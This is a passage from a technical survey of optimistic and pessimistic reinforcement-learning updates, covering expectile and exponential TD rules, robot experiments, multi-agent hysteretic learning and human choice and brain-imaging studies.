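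One set of tests used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that learns from the return of a whole episode instead of TD errors, with β = −0.1 and β = 0.1. In unmodified CartPole, the risk-neutral and risk-sensitive agents performed about equally well. As the pole length moved away from 0.5, the risk-neutral agent's worst returns fell quickly. Both risk-sensitive agents handled a wider range of lengths, and the risk-averse one did best. The pattern was similar in Acrobot, where REINFORCE failed to learn until the researchers subtracted a baseline from the returns, a common way to reduce the variance of the updates. The exponential versions learned without a baseline.

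The other set used their actor-critic method. In CartPole, the risk-neutral agent needed 5,000 training episodes to perform about as well as the risk-sensitive agents did after 2,000. Longer poles lowered its worst returns. A positive β made the policy slightly more robust, and a negative β made it much more so. Any negative value close to zero worked about equally well. In Acrobot, risk aversion helped only when the change in length was small. (As printed, the actor's update divides by |β|, which would make good actions less likely when β is negative. Dividing by β, as in their objective, gives the right direction.)

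Risk aversion probably doesn't account for all of these gains. At β = −0.001, a return with a standard deviation of 30 loses only 0.45 in value, compared with a maximum of about 100. The theoretical guarantee is useless at such a small β. For the coin gamble with a 40% chance of winning, it ensures only that the average is above −15. It also doesn't apply to CartPole, because a different pole length leads to next states that had zero probability during training, which makes the divergence infinite.

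A positive β also helped, which suggests that the exponential improves learning in some other way, perhaps by changing the sizes of the updates. Another possible explanation is that the agent's own random actions are the main source of chance in CartPole. A risk-averse agent would then avoid positions from which one wrong push ends the episode, and those positions may also be dangerous with a longer pole. Noorani and colleagues chose the learning rates by looking at the learning curves, which makes comparisons of training speed somewhat less certain.

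In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024), Enders and colleagues changed the probabilities of events instead of the physics. They report that an agent trained with the entropic measure was more robust than its risk-neutral version and did no worse under the original probabilities. Rewarding the agent for keeping its actions random made it even more robust but lowered its performance under the original probabilities. Their method had the better weighted average of robustness and performance under the original probabilities when the latter had a weight of at least 37%. Varying the training data also worked well, but it is less generally applicable.

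Udovichenko and colleagues reused this environment, a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent collects items and delivers them for a reward of 15. They trained with β = −0.1 and tested with different probabilities of items appearing. Over three runs with each loss, the squared exponential loss destabilised training, while the Itakura-Saito loss and the sigmoid rule's loss performed about equally well. These results agree with the hedging results on stability, but three runs are too few to detect a modest difference between the two better losses.

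*Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* tested the two-slope rule more broadly. It replaced TD3's two critics with a single critic trained on the expectile loss, and chose the best κ for each task from 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The tests used five simulated robots and changed one, two or three physical parameters at a time. Each method had ten training runs per task, followed by 30 test episodes in each of 10, 100 or 1,000 variants of the environment.

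The expectile agent's worst average return over the variants was higher than TD3's on all 15 tasks, and its mean over the variants was higher on 13. Some gains were large. With one parameter changed, the walking robot's worst score was 680 with TD3 and 2,770 with the expectile agent. Other gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

The next table gives the worst scores when three parameters changed. It also includes M2TD3, which trains on the variants and optimises for the worst of them, and agents trained on randomly chosen variants, with and without the expectile loss.

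| Robot | TD3 | Expectile loss | M2TD3 | Random variants | Random variants and expectile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −990 | −940 | 100 | −320 | 280 |
| HalfCheetah | −610 | −557 | 930 | 1,090 | 1,020 |
| Hopper | 140 | 250 | 280 | 210 | 390 |
| Walker | 170 | 650 | 1,340 | 1,320 | 1,140 |
| Humanoid | 57,000 | 71,000 | 62,000 | 54,000 | 84,000 |

Training on the variants usually helped more than the expectile loss alone. Combining the two gave a better worst-case score than M2TD3 on 9 of the 15 tasks, and than random variants alone on 10. A designer who can simulate the likely changes should therefore train on them, and can also add a pessimistic update. The pessimistic update is most useful when only the original environment is available.

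The expectile agent was also better on four of the five robots when nothing changed. On Ant, it scored 4,460, compared with 3,650 for standard TD3 and 1,900 for TD3 with one critic. Q-learning methods tend to overestimate values because they select actions whose estimates are too high. Giving more weight to negative errors counteracts this, so part of the apparent robustness may come from more accurate values and better training. Choosing κ separately for each task also favours the method, although a version that adjusted κ automatically during training did nearly as well.

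## Derivations and robot experiments: optimistic and pessimistic updates

Pessimistic and optimistic updates can each improve an agent's values even in a task without risk, because errors have causes other than luck. Suppose an agent with κ = −0.5 is learning V(s), and its target is 10 half of the time and 0 the other half. V(s) settles at 7.5 whatever makes the target vary, but how good that estimate is depends on the cause.

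- If a coin toss decides the payoff, the state is worth 5 on average and always will be. The extra 2.5 is optimism about luck.
- If one action pays 10 and another pays 0, and the agent still picks between them at random, the state will be worth 10 once the agent chooses well. Optimism about its own future choices moves the estimate in the right direction.
- If the next state is worth 5 but the agent's estimate of it jumps between 0 and 10 during training, the extra 2.5 is optimism about a poorly known value. It disappears when the estimate settles.

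A function of δ treats all three cases alike, so a designer who wants only one of these kinds of optimism has to keep the other causes of variation out of the asymmetric function's input.

### Optimism about actions but not about luck

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded experience without letting it act. Standard Q-learning is unreliable here because its target contains the highest Q-value in the next state. That value may belong to an action missing from the data, and the network's estimate of it may be far too high. The agent can't correct the error by trying the action.

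Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the maximum with an expectile. Their agent learns V(s) as an upper expectile of Q(s, a) over the actions recorded in state s. It uses ordinary squared error to learn Q(s, a) as the average of r + γV(s′). The asymmetric loss therefore applies to the choice of action, while chance transitions are averaged. Kostrikov and colleagues considered applying the asymmetric loss to the whole TD error, but a high target could then reflect a "lucky" transition instead of a good action. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) likewise explains that the separate value function is needed because random transitions also affect the target.

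Suppose the data contain the coin gamble and the sure 4 equally often, and τ = 0.9, which corresponds to κ = −0.8. The agent learns Q-values of 5 and 4, and their expectile is 4.9, close to the value of the better action. If the agent instead applied the asymmetric loss to the whole TD error, it would value the gamble at 9 and the choice between the two options at 8.5. It would then choose the gamble even over a sure 8.

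Kostrikov and colleagues proved that V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1. How close it gets at a given τ depends on how often that action appears in the data. If an action worth 10 makes up 1% of the records and the other actions are worth nothing, V(s) is only 0.83 at τ = 0.9 and 5 at τ = 0.99. But raising τ also makes the values harder to learn. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving each one a weight that grows exponentially with Q(s, a) − V(s).

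The first test of the method used a small maze where a quarter of all moves led to a random place. The data contained one optimal path and 99 random ones. With τ = 0.95, the learned values were close to the optimal ones. A method that learned the average value of the recorded behaviour gave values that fell too quickly with distance from the goal.

The larger tests used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data. In six of its tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, often by joining pieces of several poor routes. Implicit Q-learning had a total score of 378 on these tasks, compared with 304 for the best earlier method and 125 for one that learned only average values. It needed large values of τ to do well on them. On nine walking and running tasks, where many recordings were already good, it scored 692, compared with 699 for the best earlier method. The optimism therefore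 helped most where the agent had to work out what better choices could achieve. The experiments did not include the version with the asymmetric loss on the whole TD error, so only the theoretical argument supports separating actions from luck.

Those scores were the state of the art in 2021. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* calls the method widely used, *PIQL* (2025) builds on it, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches its loss function with example code. The method is sensitive to details, however. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high expectile lowered the total score by 16.2% and that leaving out reward normalisation lowered it by 17.2%. Expectiles scale with the rewards, but the exponential weights in the policy step do not, which may explain the effect of reward normalisation.

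The method's values are higher than the average over recorded actions but usually lower than a maximum that includes unrecorded ones, so descriptions of the method can seem to contradict one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as the degree of optimism within the data, while *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) calls the values conservative.

### Teams that are still exploring

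When several agents learn together without seeing one another's actions, a teammate's choice looks random. Suppose action A gives an agent a reward of 10 if its teammate also picks A and nothing otherwise, while action B always gives 4. If the teammate picks A 30% of the time, a standard agent values A at 3 and chooses B. Two such agents can end up with 4 each, even though they would get 10 each if both chose A.

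*Hysteretic Q-Learning* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2007) proposed a larger step size for positive errors than for negative ones, which is the two-slope rule with a negative κ. In most of the paper's tests the ratio was 10 to 1, so κ ≈ −0.82. At that ratio, the rule multiplies the odds of the good outcome by 10, which turns 30% into 81%, so the agent values A at 8.1 and picks it. If its teammate learns in the same way, A soon yields 10 every time.

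This makes the agent optimistic about its teammate's future choices, but equally optimistic about luck. It would also value a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of winning 10 at 8.1, and no amount of data would correct this. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the method is used in the hope that good experiences come from better actions and not from chance.

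An older method, distributed Q-learning, ignores negative errors, so a single lucky outcome can raise an estimate permanently. Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, chose hysteretic learning for their networks partly because it lets such estimates come down again. However, they come down only to the expectile, not to the mean.

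Matignon and colleagues compared the methods in two games with three actions per player and a shared reward. In the "climbing game", the players receive a large penalty if one of them deviates from the best pair of actions. Standard Q-learners settled on the best pair in 12.1% of 3,000 trials, distributed Q-learners in 95.8% and hysteretic learners in 99.5%. The "penalty game" has two equally good pairs, and the players are penalised if they mix them. Distributed Q-learners coordinated in only 50.6% of trials, because each saw two equally attractive actions and ignored the penalties for a mismatch. Hysteretic learners coordinated in 99.8%. The rewards in both games were fixed and exploration faded during each trial, so the agents' optimism about each other was justified.

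Another test simulated two predators that had to catch a prey together. Hysteretic learners did as well as a single learner that controlled both predators, and each stored only a fifth as many values. Because the prey moved at random, the hysteretic learners must also have given lucky outcomes somewhat too much weight. They still learned to hunt, but the number of captures does not measure how accurate their values were.

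Luck causes more trouble when it affects which actions are best. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) describes a version of the climbing game in which one of the inferior pairs of actions gives a random reward. An agent has to work out whether a high reward came from its teammate or from chance. Large teams make this harder. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 65% for ten agents and ε = 10%. The best size for the smaller step therefore depends on how much the others explore, and *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) mentions this dependence as an explanation for the method's failures in some tasks.

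### Deriving the exponential update from inference

In both methods, the designers chose the asymmetry by hand. Another line of work derives it from control as inference, an approach that rewrites the problem of acting well as a problem about probabilities. It introduces a variable O that equals 1 if the agent's future is optimal and 0 if it is not. The probability that O equals 1 grows exponentially with value:

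p = exp(β(V(s) − R̄)),

where β is positive and R̄ is an upper limit on the return, which keeps p below 1. With R̄ = 10 and β = 0.1, a state worth 5 has p = 0.61 and a state worth 9 has p = 0.90. Once the agent has acted and seen the result, it can compute a better-informed probability q by putting the target in place of V(s). Learning then means moving p towards q.

Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization*, measured the gap between the two with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of its arguments. Reducing KL(p, q) changes V in proportion to

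βδ + log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The logarithm contains R̄, which is usually unknown. As β grows, p and q shrink towards zero and the logarithm becomes negligible, which leaves the standard update.

The other order gives the optimistic update. For a variable with two values,

KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The derivative of p with respect to V is βp, so the derivative of the divergence is −β(q − p)/(1 − p). A small step downhill therefore changes V in proportion to

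(q − p)/(1 − p) = [p/(1 − p)]·(exp(βδ) − 1),

because q/p = exp(βδ). The unknown R̄ now appears only in the factor p/(1 − p), which is positive and does not depend on the target. Kobayashi drops this factor and rescales the rest to get

f(δ) = (exp(βδ) − 1)/β.

At β = 0.1, an error of +5 becomes +6.49 and an error of −5 becomes −3.93. Dropping the factor leaves the fixed point of a single estimate unchanged, though in a network it changes how much weight each state receives.

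Kobayashi expects the estimate to converge to the correct value because f(δ) is zero only when δ is zero. That holds if the target is constant. If the target varies, the agent learns the entropic value, which is 6.20 for the coin gamble at β = 0.1. Because the critic learns V(s), the agent is optimistic about its own randomly drawn actions as well as random outcomes in the environment. The actor also uses f(δ), so a positive δ raises an action's probability more than an equally large negative δ lowers it.

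Kobayashi sets β from a parameter η between 0 and 1 and a running estimate Δ of the largest recent errors. A positive error of size Δ counts 1/(1 − η) times as much as a negative error of the same size, so it gets twice the weight when η = 0.5 and ten times the weight when η = 0.9. Because Δ follows the scale of the rewards, measuring them in cents instead of dollars no longer changes the agent's preferences. But β rises as errors shrink, so the agent's attitude to a given gamble can change during training.

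The first experiment used a simulated double pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, with 20 random seeds for each setting. Scores rose with optimism. Some agents with η = 0.9 outperformed all others, but value estimates at that setting were less accurate and scores varied more. Kobayashi considers η = 0.5 the best compromise. The standard update mostly failed on these tasks, but not for lack of optimism, since the new method succeeded with almost none. Kobayashi attributes the failure to an unstable correction for old data that only the standard method needs.

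In a second experiment, an agent with η = 0.5 learned to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, while PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, failed. PPO stored less past experience than usual, and the experiment did not test the new method without optimism. Both experiments replayed transitions with large errors more often. For the optimistic agents, the replay rate depended on f(δ). This made them more optimistic, so η alone does not describe their risk sensitivity.

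### Pessimism and the DROP algorithm

The exponential in the definition of optimality is a choice. Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, applied it to the probability of failure instead:

probability that O = 0: exp(−β(V(s) − R̲)),

where R̲ is a lower limit on the return. A higher value still makes success more likely, and the same steps now lead to

f(δ) = (1 − exp(−βδ))/β.

This is the previous function with the sign of β reversed, so the agent is pessimistic. Two seemingly reasonable definitions therefore give opposite attitudes to risk. The derivation shows how an exponential update can arise but gives no reason to prefer optimism to pessimism.

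DROP combines optimistic and pessimistic updates. It trains nine value functions, with η spaced evenly from −0.6 to 0.6, where negative η is pessimistic. If Δ were 5, the nine estimates for the coin gamble would range from 2.97 to 7.03. For each transition, the algorithm computes nine transformed errors, and the actor uses their median. Kobayashi notes that this median may lean towards optimism or pessimism depending on the situation, so the policy is not consistently risk-averse or risk-seeking. Unlike many exploration methods, DROP doesn't estimate the uncertainty of each value, which saves computation.

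Kobayashi compared five methods on three simulated robots, each in two physics simulators, with 12 seeds per method. A single optimistic value function (η = 0.6) did well with a running robot that tends to get stuck standing still, where optimism encourages exploration. A neutral or pessimistic one did better with a four-legged robot that easily falls over. DROP was the only method to succeed on all six tasks.

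This result shows that the combination can work, but not that mixing optimism and pessimism is the reason. The three simpler versions each had one value function, and the comparison did not include a version with nine neutral value functions. Kobayashi also tuned the number of value functions and the range of η for DROP on these tasks.

The fifth method trained nine value functions with two-slope updates and κ from −0.6 to 0.6. It did badly, and its TD errors failed to shrink on some tasks. Kobayashi blames the abrupt change at δ = 0, but only the slope jumps there, and the expectile agents described earlier learned well with the same kink and with κ as high as 0.6. The two-slope updates were also more lopsided than DROP's, since at the most extreme settings they weight positive and negative errors 4 to 1, while DROP's ratio is 5 to 2 for errors of size Δ and close to 1 for small ones. A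 fairer test would have tuned the range of κ separately.

In a further test, DROP learned three other tasks reliably, while two established methods, SAC and its distributional version DSAC-T, got stuck with mediocre policies. This result is more convincing than the first comparison because the tasks were new. But SAC and DSAC-T used DROP's network size, optimiser and replay settings where possible, and other settings might have improved their results.

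### The logarithmic term

Takahashi and colleagues went back to the standard order of the divergence and kept the logarithm that the usual derivation drops. Dividing the earlier expression by 1 + β gives

(1 − λ)δ + λ log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)], with λ = 1/(1 + β).

When β is small, 1 − p is approximately β(R̄ − V), and likewise for q. Writing X for the target, the logarithmic term is then about

log[(R̄ − V)/(R̄ − X)].

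It depends on the ratio of two distances from the upper limit. Takahashi and colleagues recognised this as the Weber-Fechner law of perception, under which the same change feels smaller when the original stimulus is stronger. For example, people easily notice an extra candle in a room with one candle but not in a room with a hundred.

The term requires a known limit on the return. To get one, they split each reward into a positive part and a negative part, and the agent learns separate values and policies for rewards and punishments. Punishments can never exceed zero, which gives an upper limit. Rewards can never fall below zero, and the inverted definition of optimality turns this lower limit into a similar rule. For small β, the logarithmic terms become

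log(X/V) for rewards, and log(|V|/|X|) for punishments.

If the agent expects a reward of 0.01 and the target is 0.1, δ is 0.09 but the logarithmic term is 2.3. If it expects 10 and the target is 10.09, δ is still 0.09 but the logarithmic term is 0.009. The agent therefore reacts strongly to its first small rewards and less to equal improvements later. For punishments, an equal reduction produces a larger term when the punishment is already small, so the agent keeps trying to eliminate small punishments.

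Takahashi and colleagues do not discuss what value such an agent assigns to a gamble, but the rule implies an answer. With the logarithmic term alone, the estimate for a gamble with positive payoffs settles where

E[log(X/V)] = 0, which gives V = exp(E[log X]).

This is the geometric mean. For a gamble that pays 9 or 1 with equal chance, the mean is 5 but the geometric mean is √9 = 3, so the agent prefers a sure 4. If the payoffs are −9 or −1, the agent values the gamble at −3 and prefers it to a sure −4, even though it loses 5 on average. A purely logarithmic agent is cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses. With the linear term included, the value lies between the mean and the purely logarithmic value.

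The coin gamble breaks the rule because a final payoff of 0 makes the logarithm minus infinity. In longer tasks, the target usually includes a positive value for the next state, which avoids the problem.

The logarithmic term is not a function of δ alone, so the theory of the earlier sections does not apply to it. For example, a logarithmic agent that prefers a sure 4 to a gamble between 9 and 1 switches to the gamble if we add 100 to every payoff, because it values the new gamble, between 109 and 101, at 104.92, which is more than the sure 104. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change its choices.

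### From a pendulum to a real valve

In the first test of the rule, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright. It received rewards for height and punishments for speed and force. Takahashi and colleagues trained 50 agents at each of four settings, from standard TD learning to an update with a strong logarithmic term. With a strong logarithmic term for both rewards and punishments, agents were slower to collect rewards but avoided most of the temporary rise in punishment that standard agents went through. With a strong term for punishments and a weak one for rewards, agents kept most of this benefit and reached the same rewards as standard agents with little delay.

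The agent's sensitivity to small punishments is a more likely explanation for the lower punishments than risk aversion, because the logarithmic term makes the agent risk-seeking about losses. This sensitivity may also have discouraged exploration.

The second test simulated a three-fingered robot hand that had to turn a valve while keeping its fingers near their starting position, with 20 seeds per version. Applying the logarithmic term only to rewards slowed learning, though punishments were lower because the robot moved less. Applying it only to punishments made rewards improve much faster and eventually produced the lowest punishments. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the robot learned faster because its fingers stayed in a useful range. If so, the benefit depends on how the designer divides the goals between rewards and punishments. The researchers acknowledge that this division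 matters more for their method than for standard TD learning.

On a real robot hand, the researchers applied the logarithmic term to both rewards and punishments and trained five policies with each method. The hand had to turn a valve and stop it after half a turn. The new method earned higher rewards throughout training but also received slightly larger punishments. The researchers think it made better use of the few early movements that happened to turn the valve, which fits its strong response to small first rewards. In simulation, however, the logarithmic term for rewards had slowed learning, and they had not tested it together with the term for punishments.

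After training, each policy made ten attempts. The new method brought the valve within 45 degrees of the target in 41 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 for the standard method. Even if all 100 attempts were independent, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in five. But attempts by the same policy were not independent, and one poor policy could account for the whole gap. Establishing whether the logarithmic term helps would take many more training runs on the real hand.

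## Human experiments: choices under risk and brain imaging

Psychologists have to infer how a person learns, including which function transforms the person's temporal-difference errors, from choices and payoffs alone. They usually fit several learning rules to the choices and compare how well each rule predicts them.

### Fitting a learning rule to choices

To turn a model's values into choice probabilities, researchers usually use the softmax rule. For two options A and B, it is

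P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]/T)),

where T is the temperature. The researcher runs the model through one participant's choices and payoffs, in order. Before each choice, the model gives a probability for what the participant then did, and after each payoff it updates the value of the chosen option. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the researcher looks for the parameters that maximise its logarithm, L.

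In the earlier example, with the coin gamble valued at 5, the sure payment at 4 and T = 1, the chance of gambling was 73%. If a participant gambles and wins, the chance of gambling again rises to 82% in a model with α = 0.1 and κ = 0, and to 78% in one with α = 0.1 and κ = 0.5. After a loss, it falls to 62% and 56%, respectively. These predictions are so similar that one choice can hardly distinguish the models, so these experiments need many choices from each person.

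A rule with extra parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler rule that it contains as a special case. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this:

BIC = −2L + k log n,

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of choices. Lower scores are better. With 240 choices, an extra parameter has to raise L by more than 2.7 to improve the score.

### Sure 20 cents or a chance of 40

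In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012) gave 16 people a gamble much like the coin. Participants played five slot machines on a screen. One always paid 40 cents, one always paid 20, two paid nothing, and one paid 40 or 0 with equal chance. Participants had to learn these payoffs by playing.

The main comparison was between the gamble and the sure 20 cents, which have the same mean. Even slight risk aversion shows up in this choice, unlike in the choice between the coin and a sure 4. Participants chose between the gamble and the sure 20 cents in 30 of 234 trials. On many other trials they could play only one machine, so they kept learning about the gamble even if they disliked it. This makes it less likely that they avoided the gamble merely because early bad luck had left them with a low estimate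 of its value. Most participants preferred the sure payment, and individual preferences shifted between sessions. A few preferred the gamble, which early bad luck cannot explain.

The researchers fitted three models to each person's choices. One was standard TD learning. The second gave 40 cents a utility of a times that of 20 cents, so that a below 2 means risk aversion. The third was the two-slope rule, written with one learning rate for positive errors, α₊, and another for negative errors, α₋. In this notation,

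κ = (α₋ − α₊)/(α₋ + α₊).

The model with separate learning rates fit significantly better than standard TD learning for 14 of the 16 participants, and the utility model did so for six. The model with separate learning rates also fit better than the utility model, which has the same number of parameters, for 15 participants.

The fitted κ correlated at 0.90 with how often a participant chose the sure payment over the gamble, but this is limited evidence because the researchers estimated κ from the same choices. The utility parameter correlated with those choices just as strongly, with a rank correlation of −0.91. The direct comparison of fits is better evidence because the models differ in their other predictions. Under the utility model, someone who avoids the gamble because 40 cents feels like little more than 20 should also often confuse the sure 40 with the sure 20, whereas unequal learning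 rates do not cause this confusion.

### Learned values in the nucleus accumbens

Participants played while their brains were scanned with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Niv and colleagues focused on the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that receives input from dopamine neurons. They first checked that its signal behaved like a TD error. Such a signal should increase with the machine's value when the machine appears. When the payoff arrives, the signal should increase with the payoff and decrease with the value the person expected. All three relations held on both sides of the brain.

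When a machine appears, the TD error equals the machine's learned value, so the researchers could estimate that value from the brain signal. They used only trials with a single machine, because people choose a machine more often when they currently overvalue it, which would bias estimates from choice trials. Participants whose signal was higher for the sure 20 cents than for the gamble chose the sure payment more often, with a correlation of 0.60. With only 16 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.15 to 0.84.

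The utility model predicts that risk-averse people should also have a compressed response to the sure 40 cents compared with the sure 20. The researchers found no such relation. They call this null result inconclusive, but add that the analysis had about as much statistical power as the one in which they found an effect.

The accumbens response to the payoffs themselves showed no asymmetry related to risk attitude, so it looked more like the prediction error δ than the transformed error f(δ). Niv and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry could arise afterwards, because synapses strengthen and weaken through different processes and may not respond equally to a rise and a fall in dopamine.

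### A disorder that may alter learning from errors

DYT1 dystonia, a rare genetic disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions, offered a way to test that suggestion. In rodents with the same mutation, synapses from the cortex to the striatum, the larger structure that contains the accumbens, strengthen too easily and weaken too little. Arkadir, Radulescu and colleagues (2016), in *DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans*, predicted that patients would learn more from positive errors than other people do and would therefore gamble more.

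The experiment compared 13 patients with 13 healthy controls matched for age and sex. Participants chose between a sure 5 cents and the coin from the running example, which paid 10 cents or nothing. Patients gambled 44% of the time and controls 25%. Patients with more severe symptoms gambled more, with a correlation of 0.62. The average fitted κ was 0.05 for patients and 0.34 for controls, which corresponds to valuing the coin at 4.75 and 3.30 cents. If offered a sure 4 cents instead, the average control would thus take it, while the average patient would still prefer the coin.

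The patients do not appear to have chosen at random, although their 44% gambling rate is close to the 50% that random choice would produce. They picked the better of two sure payments 92% of the time, about as often as controls, and they gambled more after a win than after a loss. Unequal learning rates fit better than a utility function for only 15 of 26 people, which is weaker evidence than in the earlier experiment. The study's main strength is that the researchers predicted the direction of the effect from rodent synapses before they saw any human choices. However, they did not measure synapses in the patients, and the mutation may affect decisions in other ways.

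### An investment game

Choices in the slot machine task did not affect later ones, so the task could not test a rule for decisions with several steps. Shen and colleagues had 30 healthy young adults play 80 rounds of an investment game with three decisions per round. For each decision, a participant put 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros into a stock and gained or lost in proportion to the investment. Large investments led to different later stocks than small ones. Players who always invested 2 or 3 euros earned 90 per round on average, while those who always invested 0 or 1 lost 9.75.

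Seventeen people mostly followed the most profitable path, six mostly followed the losing one, and seven had no clear preference. Aversion to variable totals is unlikely to explain why the six stayed on the losing path, because the two paths differ by almost 100 per round and their reported standard deviations are only 14.9 and 6.9. Some of the six may never have learned what larger investments could earn. A model with transformed errors can fit such behaviour, because the transformation f also acts on errors that come from not knowing the payoffs.

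The researchers compared standard Q-learning with two alternatives that applied the same family of power functions, one to the TD error and the other to the reward. Transforming the TD error lowered the BIC by 500.14 relative to standard Q-learning, while transforming the reward lowered it by 23.10.

These scores are probably totals over all 30 people, since an average gap of 500 per person would mean that standard Q-learning predicted little better than guessing. If so, with 240 choices per person, transforming the errors raised the typical probability that the model assigned to an actual choice by about 7%, for instance from 50% to 53.5%. Transforming the rewards raised it by about 5%. Much of the BIC gap between these two models therefore comes from the penalty for extra parameters, which is too large for the reward model. Doubling that model's whole utility function has the same effect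 as halving the temperature, so one of its seven parameters is redundant. Without the penalty for that parameter, its score would be about −190. The model with transformed errors would still score better, but by a smaller margin.

The two-slope rule is a special case of the family, but Shen and colleagues did not report its score separately. The improvement could therefore come from the function's unequal slopes, its curvature, or both.

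For most participants, the fitted function was concave for positive errors and convex for negative ones, like the square root. Shen and colleagues consider this consistent with prospect theory. But as the earlier calculations showed, a function of this shape makes an agent underweight rare outcomes, whereas in prospect theory people overweight them. The shape agrees better with research on choices from experience, in which people underweight rare events. The fitted functions also implied that the people who avoided the profitable path undervalued their rewards by about a tenth of the range between the worst and the best. For the coin gamble, that would mean a value of 4 instead of 5.

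In the brain imaging, the fitted model's TD errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens. Its Q-values correlated negatively with activity in the striatum, the insula and the cingulate cortex, while Q-values from standard Q-learning did not predict activity even at a lenient threshold. But finding a significant result for only one model does not establish that the models differ significantly. The TD errors also correlated with the rewards at above 0.7, so the researchers did not model reward separately, and the striatal signal could reflect reward itself. The slot-machine study's three-part check on the accumbens is less vulnerable to this problem.

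### A card game without a safe option

In *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk*, Shahdoust, Cowan and colleagues (2026) studied 47 people, ten of them with epilepsy. Participants saw a card from 1 to 9 and guessed whether it was higher or lower than an opponent's hidden card. They won a hypothetical 50 cents for a correct guess and lost the same amount for a wrong one. The cards came from three decks, one evenly distributed, one with mostly low cards and one with mostly high cards.

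A model with separate learning rates had the best BIC of five models. It also came closest to the running total of rewards for 31 of the 47 participants. Participants answered faster when the model's values for "higher" and "lower" were far apart.

This is evidence about learning but provides little information about attitudes to risk. Both guesses can win or lose the same amount, so any agent with an increasing f, whether risk-averse or risk-seeking, ends up preferring the guess that is more likely to be right. The fitted learning rate for losses was often close to zero, the opposite of the pattern in most of the slot-machine players. An agent that ignores losses would eventually assign a value of nearly 50 cents to every guess that sometimes wins.

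Prior knowledge may explain part of this result. People already know that a 9 is a high card, but the models start with values near zero and must learn the right response to each card in each deck separately. A high learning rate for wins and a low one for losses lets a model settle on a response after one success, which could mimic the participants' prior knowledge. Shahdoust and colleagues also mention that a habit of repeating choices might account for some of the asymmetry, but none of their five models included such a habit.

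### Repeating a choice

People who learn more from good surprises than from bad ones tend to repeat their choices, because wins raise the value of a choice more than losses lower it. People who like to repeat choices regardless of the outcome produce similar data. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, showed that researchers can easily confuse the two.

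Their repetition model keeps a trace C for each option. After every choice, the trace of the chosen option moves a fraction τ of the way towards 1, and the other option's trace moves the same fraction towards 0. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]/T − φ[C(A) − C(B)])).

A positive φ makes the agent repeat its choices regardless of the payoffs. If τ = 1, only the last choice matters, while with a smaller τ, older choices matter too.

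The researchers simulated agents with equal learning rates for positive and negative errors and a strong tendency to repeat choices. When they fitted a model without a repetition term, its estimated learning rate was higher for positive errors, although the agents had no such bias. Conversely, when they fitted a model with repetition but equal learning rates to agents that learn asymmetrically, the fit showed a false tendency to repeat. A hybrid model with both features recovered the correct pattern in each case.

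They then fitted the hybrid to choices from a large online experiment and two earlier studies. In the tasks where participants also saw what the other option would have paid, they seemed to show a confirmation bias, learning more from better-than-expected outcomes for the option they had chosen and from worse-than-expected outcomes for the one they had rejected.

| Data | People | Without a repetition term | With a gradual repetition term |
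|---|---|---|---|
| Online, own payoff shown | 143 | Positive errors count more | No asymmetry detected |
| Online, both payoffs shown | 143 | Confirmation bias | No bias detected |
| Palminteri and colleagues, own payoff shown | 20 | Positive errors count more | No asymmetry detected |
| Palminteri and colleagues, both payoffs shown | 20 | Confirmation bias | Smaller bias |
| Niv and colleagues | 16 | Negative errors count more | Negative errors count more |

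The results depended on how many past choices the trace covered. When the hybrid model's trace covered only the last choice, both biases in the online data remained significant. An earlier comparison by Palminteri and colleagues had favoured asymmetric learning over repetition, but its repetition model also used only the last choice.

A tendency to repeat choices does not explain the slot-machine result. Repetition makes people look as if they favour positive errors, whereas most of the slot-machine players favoured negative ones, and their fitted φ was close to zero. The trials with only one machine may also have interrupted any habit of repeating choices. Even so, Sugawara and Katahira found that separate learning rates did not fit these data reliably better than standard learning. They averaged the evidence over the group and used a different measure of fit, so their finding does not directly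 contradict the earlier count of 14 out of 16, but it weakens the case for separate learning rates.

Researchers still disagree about how much repetition explains. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* (2024) treats plain repetition as the simpler explanation for some apparent optimism in learning. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, cite a meta-analysis that found both repetition and asymmetric learning in people. A sensible default is therefore to include both in the model and estimate their sizes from the data.

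### Normalised rewards

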